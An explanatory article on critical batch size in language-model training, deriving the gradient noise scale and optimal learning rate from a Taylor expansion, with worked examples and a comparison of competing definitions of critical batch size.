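# Critical batch size in large-model training, and why theoretical learning rates are treated as guidance

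## Batches, gradients and learning rates

Critical batch size is the number of training examples per step beyond which adding more examples no longer reduces the number of steps proportionally. It limits how many chips can usefully share one training run. It is also related to the learning rate, which sets how far a network's parameters move at each step. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the right direction, so the parameters can move further. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives both quantities from the statistical noise in the training signal, using only a few ideas from calculus and statistics.

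### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written together as θ. For each training example x, the loss L_x(θ) measures how badly the network does on that example. In a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The goal of training is to lower L(θ), the average of this loss over all the data.

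The gradient, G, is the list of slopes of L, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough move the opposite way lowers the loss. How small the move must be depends on curvature. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. For any direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. The slope along v changes quickly when this value is high and barely changes when it is near zero.

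A Taylor expansion puts slope and curvature into one formula. If the parameters move from θ to θ − ηV, where V is a direction and η the learning rate, then

L(θ − ηV) ≈ L(θ) − η GᵀV + ½ η² VᵀHV.

The middle term is the reduction in loss from moving downhill, and it grows in proportion to η. The last term is the effect of curvature, and it grows with η². Doubling the step doubles the reduction but quadruples the curvature effect, so wherever the loss curves upward along V, there is a best step length, and a longer step reduces the loss less or increases it. The formula omits the third-order and higher terms of the expansion, which describe how the curvature changes as the parameters move. It is exact only for a quadratic loss, whose curvature is the same everywhere.

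The simplest quadratic loss is L = ½hθ², with one parameter θ and curvature h. Its slope is hθ, so a gradient step with learning rate η moves θ to (1 − ηh)θ. With h = 4 and a starting point of θ = 1, a learning rate of 0.25 reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.4, the step overshoots to −0.6, which is still closer to the minimum than the starting point. At 0.6, it overshoots to −1.4, the next step goes to 1.96, and θ keeps moving further from the minimum.

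Nobody can look up h for a real network. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to write down, so people mostly choose learning rates with only indirect knowledge of the curvature.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Computing the exact gradient would take a pass over all the data for every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses an estimate instead. It draws B examples at random, computes the gradient of the loss on each, and averages them into G_est. Then it updates the parameters:

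θ ← θ − η G_est.

The B examples form the batch, and B is the batch size, which people usually count in tokens for language models. The procedure then draws a new batch and repeats.

The average gradient over a batch of B examples equals the true gradient G in expectation, but it is noisy. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of single-example gradients, which describes how widely they scatter around G and in which directions. Variances of independent draws add, so the sum of B gradients has covariance BΣ. Dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B², so the average has covariance Σ/B. The typical error scales with the square root of the variance, so it shrinks only as 1/√B.

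Suppose the true slope along some parameter is 1, and estimates from single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. With one example, the noise is ten times the signal. Averaging 100 examples makes the two equal, and averaging 10,000 reduces the noise to a tenth of the signal. Going from 100 to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation per step and mostly refines an estimate that was already roughly right.

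The 1/B law assumes that examples are drawn independently. McCandlish and colleagues note that the factor becomes 1/B − 1/D if the examples are drawn without replacement from a finite set of D. This correction hardly matters when the batch is a tiny fraction of the dataset, and dataset size otherwise plays no role.

Small batches mostly don't waste examples, even though each step is noisy, because the noise averages out over successive steps as well as within a batch. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the ideal case, in which n steps with batch size b and learning rate η should lower the loss as much as one step with batch size nb and learning rate nη. If the parameters barely move during the n small steps, all n gradients are computed at nearly the same point, so applying them one at a time has nearly the same effect as applying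 their average once with n times the learning rate. The equivalence fails once n small steps would move the parameters far enough for the gradient to change along the way, because the single large step cannot account for that change.

### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Large models seldom train with plain SGD. Their optimizers process the gradient first, and the learning rate multiplies the result.

Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, M ← μM + G_est, and steps along M. Gradient components that keep their sign build up, while those that alternate in sign cancel. With μ = 0.9, a steady gradient builds up to ten times its size, so the same η gives a much longer step than in plain SGD.

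Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients. AdamW, the common variant for language models, also shrinks the parameters toward zero in a separate step.

The Muon optimizer (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, *Muon*, 2024) treats each weight matrix as a whole. It approximately replaces the momentum matrix, whose singular value decomposition is USVᵀ, with UVᵀ, so that strong and weak directions get steps of equal size. AdamW still updates embeddings, biases and other parameters that are not hidden-layer matrices (*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, 2026).

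*On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that Muon and its variants now well outnumber AdamW among the most capable language models whose developers have disclosed the optimizer. The optimizer matters for any formula that yields a learning rate η, because η multiplies a different vector under each one. For example, the training recipe in *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) multiplies Muon's update for each matrix by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. A learning rate tuned for AdamW carries over to Muon only with that correction. The 2018 derivation started from the raw gradient, and whether it still holds after these transformations is partly an empirical question.

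### Why batch size limits the number of chips

Data parallelism is the simplest way to spread training over many chips. Every chip holds a copy of the model and computes gradients on its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients over the network and all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme as the base of the training software at the Allen Institute for AI.

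Each chip sharing the data needs at least one example, so the number of chips cannot exceed the batch size. The practical limit is much lower. Reducing a chip's share of the batch shortens its computing time but not the time needed to exchange gradients, because the gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, whatever the batch size. Below a certain share, the chips mostly wait for the network. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates this minimum share for Google's TPU v5p chip, which performs about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and exchanges about 1.8 × 10¹¹ bytes a second along one axis of its network. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a minimum of roughly 2,550 tokens per chip, or 850 if the gradients travel along all three axes. At 850 tokens per chip, a batch of 16 million tokens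 can occupy about 18,800 chips, enough to train a model like the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 in some 17 days at half the chips' peak speed. With the same minimum share, halving the batch would halve the number of chips and double the training time.

Tao and colleagues increased the batch on eight GPUs from about 131,000 tokens to about 4.2 million by accumulating more gradients before each exchange. The share of the hardware's peak arithmetic that went into useful work rose from 25.2% to 41.4%. These were single runs, and they measured how fast the GPUs processed tokens, not how much the model learned per token.

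Engineers can also split the model itself, either by dividing each layer across chips or by giving different layers to different chips. These methods relax the ceiling but require more communication between chips. The steps must still run in order, because step 1,001 starts from the parameters that step 1,000 produced. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far training could grow if a run must finish in three months. In their baseline, chips begin to sit idle at around 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, and a run of more than about 10³¹ cannot finish in time. In their simplified formula, the largest run that keeps the chips busy grows with the square of the batch size. A bigger batch is one of the few ways to turn sequential work into parallel work, provided the extra examples still improve training.

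### Steps and examples

Training takes both time and computation. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E the number of examples processed in those steps. At a fixed batch size B, E = B × S. Given enough chips, S largely determines how long the run takes, because steps must run one after another. E largely determines the amount of computation, and therefore the cost.

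A model might reach its target after 100,000 steps with a batch of 1,000, having processed 100 million examples. If gradient noise still dominates, a batch of 2,000 reaches the same target in about 50,000 steps, with the same number of examples. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), the company's own account of the research, describes this as running twice as many chips for half as long, which halves the time and leaves the total computation unchanged. When the batch is so large that its gradient is almost exact, doubling it again doubles the number of examples processed without reducing the number of steps, so the extra chips save no time.

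Batches in current language-model training are large in absolute terms. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens by default, or about 25 million tokens per step. In one set of experiments in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, the batch grows from 8 million to 32 million tokens after the first 200 billion tokens of training. The token count alone doesn't determine whether a batch is large for a particular model.

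### The puzzle of 2018

By 2018 researchers had trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of 8,000, then 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 images, and had lost little or no efficiency per image. Meanwhile a team at OpenAI was using batches of more than a million timesteps to train an agent to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from the results of its own play. For simple Atari games, batches of several thousand timesteps were effective.

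McCandlish and colleagues asked why the useful batch size should be over a million for one task and only thousands or tens of thousands for another. Nobody could predict the useful size for a new task, so researchers usually tried different sizes to see what worked. This could mislead them, because large batches often need careful tuning, such as a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, before they show any benefit. Researchers had trained on both ImageNet and Atari for years with much smaller batches than the tasks allowed. McCandlish and colleagues proposed that the useful size varies because tasks differ in their gradient noise scale, a ratio of noise to signal in the gradient, and that a short measurement of it could replace much of the search.

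Researchers are still studying how large a batch is useful for a given model and task, and how far to trust a calculated learning rate. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines useful batch size for language models that learn from rewards, where a larger batch again turns a fixed budget of samples into fewer sequential updates, up to a point. Tao and colleagues state explicitly that critical batch size indicates when a larger batch still helps, not which learning rate to use with it.

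### Guarantee, limit, starting point

Three kinds of calculated learning rate deserve different degrees of trust. They are easy to confuse because all three can be derived from the same Taylor expansion.

If the curvature of a loss never exceeds some value λ in any direction, and the gradient is exact and not zero, then every gradient-descent step with a learning rate below 2/λ is guaranteed to lower the loss. In neural-network training, the gradient is noisy and nobody has a useful bound on the curvature everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the steps may still lower the loss.

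In the one-parameter bowl with curvature 4, the limit on a constant learning rate is 0.5, and any larger rate moves the parameter further from the minimum with every step. A rate below the limit can still be a poor choice. At 0.001, for example, the parameter would take thousands of steps to get near the minimum. A limit that is exact for a fixed bowl also may not be exact for a loss whose curvature changes during training.

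A starting point for a search only has to be near a good value. If it is off by a factor of two, the search needs a few extra trial runs. McCandlish and colleagues used their theory this way, computing a central learning rate for each batch size from a formula and training with a grid of values around it. They widened the grid whenever the best value lay at its edge. They called the formula "a reasonable starting point for grid searches" and added that they were not suggesting it gave precisely optimized learning rates.

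## The gradient noise scale and the best single step

McCandlish and colleagues centred their search grids on a formula that generalizes a result about one step of SGD. The result gives the learning rate η that lowers the loss most, on average, when the gradient comes from a batch of B examples. They derived it by putting a noisy gradient into the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss, averaging over all possible batches, and minimizing over η. The same calculation gives the noise scale, the batch size around which further increases begin to help less.

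### The best step with an exact gradient

Suppose first that the gradient G is exact. Setting V = G in the expansion gives

L(θ − ηG) ≈ L(θ) − η|G|² + ½ η² GᵀHG,

where |G|² = GᵀG is the squared length of the gradient. As a function of η, the right-hand side is a parabola. Its slope, −|G|² + η GᵀHG, is zero at

η_max = |G|² / (GᵀHG).

The ratio GᵀHG/|G|² is the curvature of the loss along the gradient, so η_max is simply one divided by that curvature. In the one-parameter bowl with curvature 4, it equals 0.25, the rate that reached the minimum in one step. Substituting η_max back into the expansion gives the largest reduction in loss that one gradient step can achieve:

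ΔL_max = ½ |G|⁴ / (GᵀHG) = ½ η_max |G|².

The downhill term contributes η_max|G|², and curvature cancels half of it. This requires GᵀHG to be positive. If the loss curves downward along G, the parabola has no minimum, and the second-order formula puts no limit on the step size.

### Adding the noise

SGD moves along the batch gradient G_est instead. Write it as G + ξ, where ξ is the error of this particular batch. The error averages to zero over all possible batches, and its covariance is Σ/B. The loss after the step is then approximately

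L(θ) − η Gᵀ(G + ξ) + ½ η² (G + ξ)ᵀH(G + ξ).

When we average over batches, Gᵀξ in the middle term becomes zero. This leaves −η|G|², so noise does not reduce the average downhill progress. The last term contains (G + ξ)ᵀH(G + ξ), which expands into GᵀHG + 2GᵀHξ + ξᵀHξ. The cross term 2GᵀHξ also averages to zero, but ξᵀHξ does not, because where the loss curves upward, noise in either direction raises the loss.

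To evaluate that average, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, use the trace, written tr, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since ξᵀHξ = tr(Hξξᵀ), and ξξᵀ averages to Σ/B, the average is tr(HΣ)/B. The expected loss after a noisy step is therefore

E[L(θ − ηG_est)] ≈ L(θ) − η|G|² + ½ η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

In the basis where H is diagonal, tr(HΣ) is the sum over directions of curvature times noise variance, so noise raises the expected loss a lot in sharply curved directions and hardly at all in flat ones. The calculation uses only the mean and covariance of the batch gradient. As 苏剑林 (2025) points out in *Rethinking Learning Rate and Batch Size (I)*, it does not assume that the noise is Gaussian or follows any other particular distribution.

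Minimizing over η works as before, with the larger bracket in place of GᵀHG:

η_opt(B) = |G|² / (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

Dividing top and bottom by GᵀHG puts this in its usual form:

η_opt(B) = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG).

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. It is a number of examples, and it is the batch size at which the noise and the true gradient contribute equally to the curvature term. At the best step, the reduction in loss is again half the downhill term, ½ η_opt|G|², so it shrinks by the same factor as the learning rate:

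ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B).

Part of this analysis predates 2018. In *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012) minimized the expected loss after one noisy step on a quadratic with a single parameter. The best rate was (1/h) × G²/(G² + variance), where h is the curvature, which is η_opt for a batch size of one. To set the learning rate automatically, they estimated the signal, the variance and the curvature during training. McCandlish and colleagues kept B in the formula and used the formula to study batch size.

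### Small and large batches

When B is much smaller than B_noise, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and

η_opt ≈ η_max B/B_noise and ΔL ≈ ΔL_max B/B_noise.

When the batch size B is much smaller than B_noise, doubling it roughly doubles both the best learning rate and the progress per step. When B is much larger than B_noise, the ratio B_noise/B is negligible, so the best learning rate levels off at η_max and the progress per step at ΔL_max.

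The change from one regime to the other is gradual. A batch of one tenth of B_noise achieves 1/11 of the maximum progress, or about 9%. A batch of B_noise achieves 50%, and a batch of ten times B_noise achieves 91%. Progress per example, ΔL(B)/B, equals ΔL_max/(B + B_noise), so any increase in parallelism loses some efficiency. Compared with a tiny batch, each example contributes only 9% less at a tenth of B_noise, but 50% less at B_noise.

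### The simple noise scale

Because the Hessian of a real network is out of reach, McCandlish and colleagues removed it from B_noise by assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, so that H is some number h times the identity matrix. Then tr(HΣ) = h tr(Σ) and GᵀHG = h|G|². The h cancels, leaving

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

B_simple is the total variance of the gradient components for one example, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, |G|². Regardless of curvature, the expected squared error of a batch gradient, relative to |G|², is B_simple/B, so at B = B_simple the typical error is as long as the true gradient. Training software can estimate B_simple from the lengths of gradients at two batch sizes, with almost no extra computation.

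### An example with two parameters

Suppose a loss has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 1 along the second, so its Hessian is H = diag(10, 1). The true gradient is G = (0.2, 1), and the per-example gradient noise has covariance Σ = diag(100, 4). The second parameter, along which the loss curves less, has the larger gradient and the smaller noise.

The squared length of the gradient is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, and GᵀHG is 10 × 0.04 + 1 × 1 = 1.4. With no noise, the best learning rate is η_max = 1.04/1.4 ≈ 0.743, and a step at that rate lowers the loss by about 0.386. The noise term is tr(HΣ) = 10 × 100 + 1 × 4 = 1,004, so B_noise = 1,004/1.4 ≈ 717. Ignoring curvature gives B_simple = 104/1.04 = 100. With a batch size of 100, the best learning rate is 0.743/(1 + 7.17) ≈ 0.091.

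| Batch size | η_opt | Expected reduction in loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 12% |
| 717 | 0.371 | 0.193 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.693 | 0.360 | 93% |
| Exact gradient | 0.743 | 0.386 | 100% |

Increasing the batch from 10 to 100 multiplies the progress per step by almost nine, but a fourteenfold increase from 717 to 10,000 less than doubles it. These learning rates are optimal only for a single step. Repeated steps at 0.743 would diverge, because the stability limit in the sharp direction is 2/10 = 0.2.

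The two noise scales differ sevenfold because they weight the directions differently. Alone, the sharp direction has a noise scale of 100/0.04 = 2,500, while the flat direction has one of 4/1 = 4. Both B_simple and B_noise are weighted averages of these two numbers. B_simple weights each direction by its squared slope, which gives the sharp direction a weight of 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. B_noise weights each direction by its squared slope times its curvature, which raises the sharp direction's weight more than sevenfold, to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

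Confusing the two by putting 100 in place of 717 in the formula gives a learning rate of 0.371 for a batch of 100, about four times the best value. At that rate, the expected loss rises by about 0.40 instead of falling by 0.047.

B_noise and B_simple can be equal even when the curvature is uneven. If we swap the noise variances in the example, so that Σ = diag(4, 100), B_simple remains 100 and B_noise becomes 140/1.4, which is also 100. In general, the ratio B_noise/B_simple equals the noise-weighted average curvature, tr(HΣ)/tr(Σ), divided by the curvature along the gradient. In the original example, the two curvatures are 9.65 and 1.35. B_noise is larger whenever the noise lies in sharper directions than the gradient.

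There is evidence that gradient noise in neural networks is larger in sharper directions. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) found that, within fully connected layers, noise variance rises roughly as a power of curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2 that depends on the layer. The exponent was close to 1 for squared-error losses and higher for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. In the example, a tenfold difference in curvature goes with a 25-fold difference in variance, which is an exponent of about 1.4. The theoretical model in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) has an exponent of exactly 1.

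The other half of the example, a gradient that lies mostly in the flat direction, has less direct support. *DOME* (2025) describes experiments that removed the sharpest directions from small-batch gradients. This discarded much of the gradients' squared length but hardly affected training speed or final accuracy. The result is consistent with sharp directions carrying mostly noise, though the experiments did not measure G itself.

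### Independent samples

McCandlish and colleagues refer to "the many unfounded assumptions" in their derivation and list most of their caveats in one place. They discuss the independence of samples only in a footnote, where they give the correction for sampling without replacement and say that their conclusions extend straightforwardly to correlated samples.

Correlation between examples in a batch raises the noise scale. Suppose a dataset contains every example m times and the copies always land in the same batch. A batch of B then holds only B/m different examples, the covariance of its average gradient is mΣ/B, and the batch needed for a given accuracy is m times larger than the formula predicts. Tokens from the same document are an obvious concern. McCandlish and colleagues varied the number and length of text sequences in their language-model experiments and found that the simple noise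 scale depended mainly on the total number of tokens. Tokens in one sequence therefore behaved nearly like separate examples. However, their standard sequences were only 20 tokens long, while those in current training are thousands of tokens long.

### Plain SGD

In SGD the update is the batch gradient times a constant, so errors cancel from the downhill term when averaged. This step of the argument fails for other optimizers. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each slope and moves every parameter by the same amount. If noise flips a sign, the parameter moves the full amount in the wrong direction, and averaging over batches does not restore the true direction. 苏剑林 notes that calculating the average update for sign descent usually requires extra assumptions, such as independent and normally distributed gradient components, and then an approximation.

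*Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeats the one-step derivation for sign descent and for spectral descent, a simplified relative of Muon. It sets the curvature to 1 in every direction and maximizes a lower bound on average progress, because the exact average is intractable. For sign descent, the noise scale is the squared ratio of the sum of the components' standard deviations to the sum of their absolute slopes. The best learning rate is proportional to 1 − √(noise scale/B).

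With the example's G and Σ, this noise scale is (10 + 2)²/(0.2 + 1)² = 100, which happens to equal B_simple. But at a batch size of 100, the SGD formula with B_simple gives half the maximum learning rate, while the sign-descent formula gives zero, meaning that no progress is guaranteed. So changing the optimizer can change both the noise scale and how the learning rate depends on it.

McCandlish and colleagues did not list the optimizer among their caveats, and they expected the formulas to remain a helpful guide with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. They also computed the noise scale from gradients rescaled as in Adam, with mixed results. By contrast, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, described SGD as a strong assumption and considered it unclear whether the noise scale should be valid at all for models trained with Adam.

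### A quadratic loss

The expansion stops at second order. McCandlish and colleagues noted that third-order terms could matter if the curvature of the loss changes along the step or if the gradient noise is lopsided. In the second case, the products of three errors in a third-order term do not average to zero. Since single updates are usually small, the researchers suspected that third-order terms would matter less than the errors from using B_simple when conditioning is poor (that is, when curvature is very uneven) and from an imperfectly tuned learning rate.

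The third-order term is small when the curvature changes little over the step. If the curvature changes by 30% from the start of the step to its end, at a constant rate, the third-order term is a third of that, or 10%, of the second-order term. The best step is shorter than η_opt if the curvature rises and longer if it falls.

Measurements mostly support treating the loss as quadratic over one step. Mutschler and Zell (2021), in *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective*, trained a small image classifier on 8% of CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 SGD steps, they measured the loss on all the training data at 167 points along the line of the step. The curves were almost parabolic, and all but the first few had similar shapes.

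Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They took checkpoints of a language model with 150 million parameters, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around each checkpoint, and continued training on the approximation. Their quadratic leaves out part of the Hessian to keep all curvatures non-negative. From the checkpoint 90% of the way through training, it predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% over a further 8.4% to 10% of the training budget. From the 10% checkpoint, it held for at most 0.3% of the budget. That is about nine steps with their largest batch, so the approximation could still be good for a single step early in training, but values of H and G measured then soon go out of date.

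### A perfectly tuned step

ΔL(B) is the progress made at the best learning rate, η_opt, and real runs seldom use exactly that rate. In the quadratic model, a learning rate of c times η_opt achieves c(2 − c) times the best reduction in loss. A rate 50% too high or too low reduces progress by a quarter. At twice η_opt the expected progress is zero, and beyond that the loss rises on average.

Keeping the learning rate fixed as the batch grows causes a larger problem. In the example, the best rate for a batch of 100 is 0.091. At that rate, even an exact gradient lowers the loss by only 0.089, less than twice the reduction at a batch of 100. Retuning the rate would lower the loss by 0.386, about eight times the reduction at 100. An experimenter who did not retune would conclude that larger batches stop helping at sizes far below B_noise.

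Li and colleagues saw a related effect when they used reinforcement learning to train a language model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size instead of tuning it for each batch size. When they raised all the rates tenfold, their estimate of the critical batch size fell from about 9,300 model responses to about 1,900, and every estimate was well below the measured noise scale. Their version of the derivation explains the difference. The critical batch size equals B_noise if the learning rate is tuned at every batch size, but if a rule sets the rate, the critical batch size also depends on the rate assigned. Because they used Adam, the experiment does not separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the optimizer.

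McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that learning rates are unlikely to be perfectly tuned, and recommended a grid search to reduce the error. They also noted that the noise scale depends strongly on the learning rate, because the rate affects which parts of the loss surface training visits. They considered this a small source of error when the rate is reasonably close to its best value, but the error is large when the rate is far from it. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the learning rate, by factors of 8 and 16, made B_simple for one language model vary by nearly a factor of ten.

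### Concern for the next step only

The derivation minimizes the loss after one step without considering where that step leaves the parameters for the next. McCandlish and colleagues called this a "strictly local picture" and warned that the greediest step is generally not the best way to train. They noted that the critical batch size would be smaller than the theory predicts if some noise helps in the long run. In Mutschler and Zell's experiments, for example, a learning rate of 0.05 took the classifier almost exactly to the lowest point in each step's direction, but the best-performing rate in their search was 0.1, which went far past that point.

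The derivation also uses the training loss. McCandlish and colleagues pointed out that it therefore doesn't address whether large batches produce models that do worse on new data, as some researchers had reported.

### Even curvature

B_simple requires equal curvature in all directions, unlike η_opt and B_noise. McCandlish and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic. Meterez and colleagues found that the curvatures they could resolve in their language model spanned six orders of magnitude.

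Poor conditioning also makes ΔL(B) an inaccurate measure of lasting progress per step, because parameters tend to oscillate across the sharp directions instead of settling steadily. McCandlish and colleagues accepted this but still expected the formula to predict the relative speed of training at different batch sizes, since errors common to all batch sizes would cancel.

To avoid measuring every curvature, Schaul and colleagues replaced them all with the largest, λ_max, which turns the formula into a lower bound on the best learning rate. For a batch of B examples, the bound is (1/λ_max)/(1 + B_simple/B). In the example with a batch of 100, it is 0.05, a little over half the true optimum of 0.091. When curvatures range over six orders of magnitude, the bound could be far too low to be useful.

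The usefulness of B_simple for choosing a batch size depends on how far it is from B_noise. McCandlish and colleagues reported that the two typically differ only by a small constant factor, particularly with training methods that improve conditioning. Merrill and colleagues objected that this doesn't help someone choose an actual batch size, because nobody knows what the factor is for a given model, or whether a single factor exists. The algebra supports their objection, because the factor is the noise-weighted curvature divided by the curvature along the gradient, and nothing in the derivation keeps that ratio constant across models or during a run.

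## What critical batch size means, and its rival definitions

The noise scale describes one training step, but a training budget covers a whole run. McCandlish and colleagues therefore summed the one-step result over a run to find how batch size trades off the number of steps against the number of examples, and they defined critical batch size from the resulting curve. Later researchers kept the name but measured different quantities, so two published values for similar models can differ several-fold even if both are correct.

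### From one step to a whole run

A step with a batch of B examples makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) times as much progress as a step with the exact gradient. Matching one exact step therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B of these steps, or B + B_noise examples in total.

Suppose a run with exact gradients needs S_min steps to reach some target loss, and let B_noise(s) be the noise scale at step s of that run. If a run with batch size B passes through the same losses and meets the same noise scales, it needs

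S = S_min + (1/B) Σ B_noise(s)

steps, where the sum covers the S_min exact steps. Multiplying by B gives the number of examples:

E = B S_min + Σ B_noise(s).

As B shrinks, E approaches the sum of the noise scales. That sum is therefore E_min, the smallest number of examples that can reach the target. The two totals become S = S_min + E_min/B and E = E_min + B S_min. It follows that S/S_min − 1 equals E_min/(B S_min), and that E/E_min − 1 equals the same fraction turned upside down. Their product is

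(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

This is the trade-off curve, and choosing a batch size means choosing a point on it. The critical batch size is the ratio of the two minimums:

B_crit = E_min/S_min.

In this derivation, B_crit is the average of B_noise over the run, with every exact step counting equally.

If a language model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens to reach its target, its B_crit is 1 million tokens.

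| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Steps / S_min | Tokens / E_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 50,000 | 12.5 billion | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion | 2 | 2 |
| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion | 1.25 | 5 |

At B_crit, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and tokens, so McCandlish and colleagues also describe it as the point where speed and computing efficiency are both half their best values.

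The curve has no sharp threshold at the critical batch size, B_crit. At any batch size B, increasing the batch slightly uses about B²/B_crit extra tokens for each step it saves. If B_crit is 1 million tokens, that is 62,500 extra tokens per saved step at a batch size of 0.25 million, 1 million at B_crit, and 16 million at a batch size of 4 million. A company in a hurry might reasonably accept more than 1 million extra tokens per saved step, while a laboratory with few chips might accept far fewer.

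### A critical batch size needs a target

The noise scale can vary a lot around its average. In the example, it might be 200,000 tokens for the first 5,000 exact steps and 1.8 million for the other 5,000. A run with a batch of 1 million tokens would then take 6,000 steps over the first part, processing 6 billion tokens where 1 billion could have been enough. The second part would take 14,000 steps and 14 billion tokens, against a minimum of 9 billion. Each part uses 5 billion tokens more than its minimum, but that excess is five times the minimum in the first part and just over half of it in the second.

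If the same run had stopped at the halfway loss, S_min would have been 5,000, E_min 1 billion, and B_crit only 200,000. So a critical batch size is hard to interpret without the loss it refers to. McCandlish and colleagues found that B_crit typically rises by a factor of ten or more during training.

They defined B_crit by fitting the curve to real runs, without using the noise scale, so it can be measured even if the theory behind the noise scale is wrong. They tuned the learning rate for each batch size and recorded how many steps and examples the model needed to reach various levels of performance. S_min and E_min are limits for very large and very small batches, so no run reaches them and both have to be estimated from the fit.

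The measurement involves some judgement because the loss fluctuates and can cross the target several times. The researchers smoothed the loss before looking for the crossing. They chose the amount of smoothing by hand and noted that it could noticeably change the results. The curve fitted most of their tasks very well, though a few Atari games consistently departed from it at very small batch sizes.

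### The 20% rule

Doubling the computation is a large overhead for a big training run. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) set a stricter limit in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, defining critical batch size as "the batch size that leads to a 20% overhead compared to linear scaling".

Their formal definition starts from a fixed model size and a budget of D tokens. Let B_opt be the batch size that gives the lowest loss for that budget, with everything else tuned, and take that loss as the target. If the number of steps fell in exact proportion as the batch size grew from B_opt, a batch of B would reach the target in D/B steps. The critical batch size is the largest B above B_opt that reaches the target in at most 1.2 times that many steps. Since tokens are steps times batch size, this is equivalent to a limit of 1.2D tokens.

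On the trade-off curve, training with a very small batch takes about E_min tokens. The 20% rule allows 20% more, so E_min + B S_min = 1.2 E_min, which gives B = 0.2 B_crit, or one fifth of the 2018 value. In the example, this is a batch of 200,000 tokens, and training takes 60,000 steps and 12 billion tokens.

In general, an overhead of x percent corresponds to a batch size of x percent of B_crit, so the 2018 definition corresponds to 100% overhead, or 50% efficiency. 50% efficiency is easy to confuse with 50% overhead. Aach and colleagues computed critical batch sizes for several overheads and equated the one for 50% overhead with the 2018 definition, but on the curve a 50% overhead gives only half of B_crit.

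One fifth is also exact only if the reference batch is negligibly small. Zhang and colleagues set B_opt to 256 sequences of 512 tokens for every model, rather than searching for it each time, because doubling the batch around that size still roughly halved the number of steps. In a blog post, they describe B_opt as the largest batch in the linear regime, which is a different quantity from the batch with the lowest loss.

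With a reference batch of that size, the 20% rule becomes B_crit/5 + 1.2 B_opt, so the second term keeps the 20% value above a fifth of B_crit. Using their fitted coefficients, the 2018 value, E_min/S_min, is about 2,190 sequences for the smallest model (85 million parameters), and the 20% value is about 745, or 34% of that. For the largest model (1.2 billion parameters), the values are about 11,130 and 2,530, a ratio of 23%. Between the two models, the 2018 value grows about fivefold and the 20% value only 3.4-fold. The growth rate therefore depends on the definition, and multiplying a published 20% value by five doesn't reliably give the 2018 value.

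Both definitions require a separate, carefully tuned run to the target for every batch size. Small differences in loss late in training can change the number of steps needed to reach the target by thousands. Zhang and colleagues' best run for their largest model reached the target loss of 2.736 more than 5,000 steps before the second best.

### Branching from a checkpoint

Merrill and colleagues wanted a cheaper measurement that would also show the critical batch size at a particular moment in training. Instead of fixing the loss and counting steps, they fixed the number of tokens and compared losses. Their method, branched training, works as follows:

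1. Take a saved checkpoint from an existing run, and note its batch size B and learning rate η.
2. Start several new runs from it. Each multiplies the batch size by a different factor k and the learning rate by √k, the scaling they chose for Adam. For SGD, they would multiply the learning rate by k.
3. Train every branch on 2 billion tokens, so that branches with larger batches take fewer steps.
4. Smooth the loss of each branch and record its final value.
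5. Find the largest k whose loss is no more than 0.01 above the loss of every branch with a smaller k. The critical batch size is k times B.

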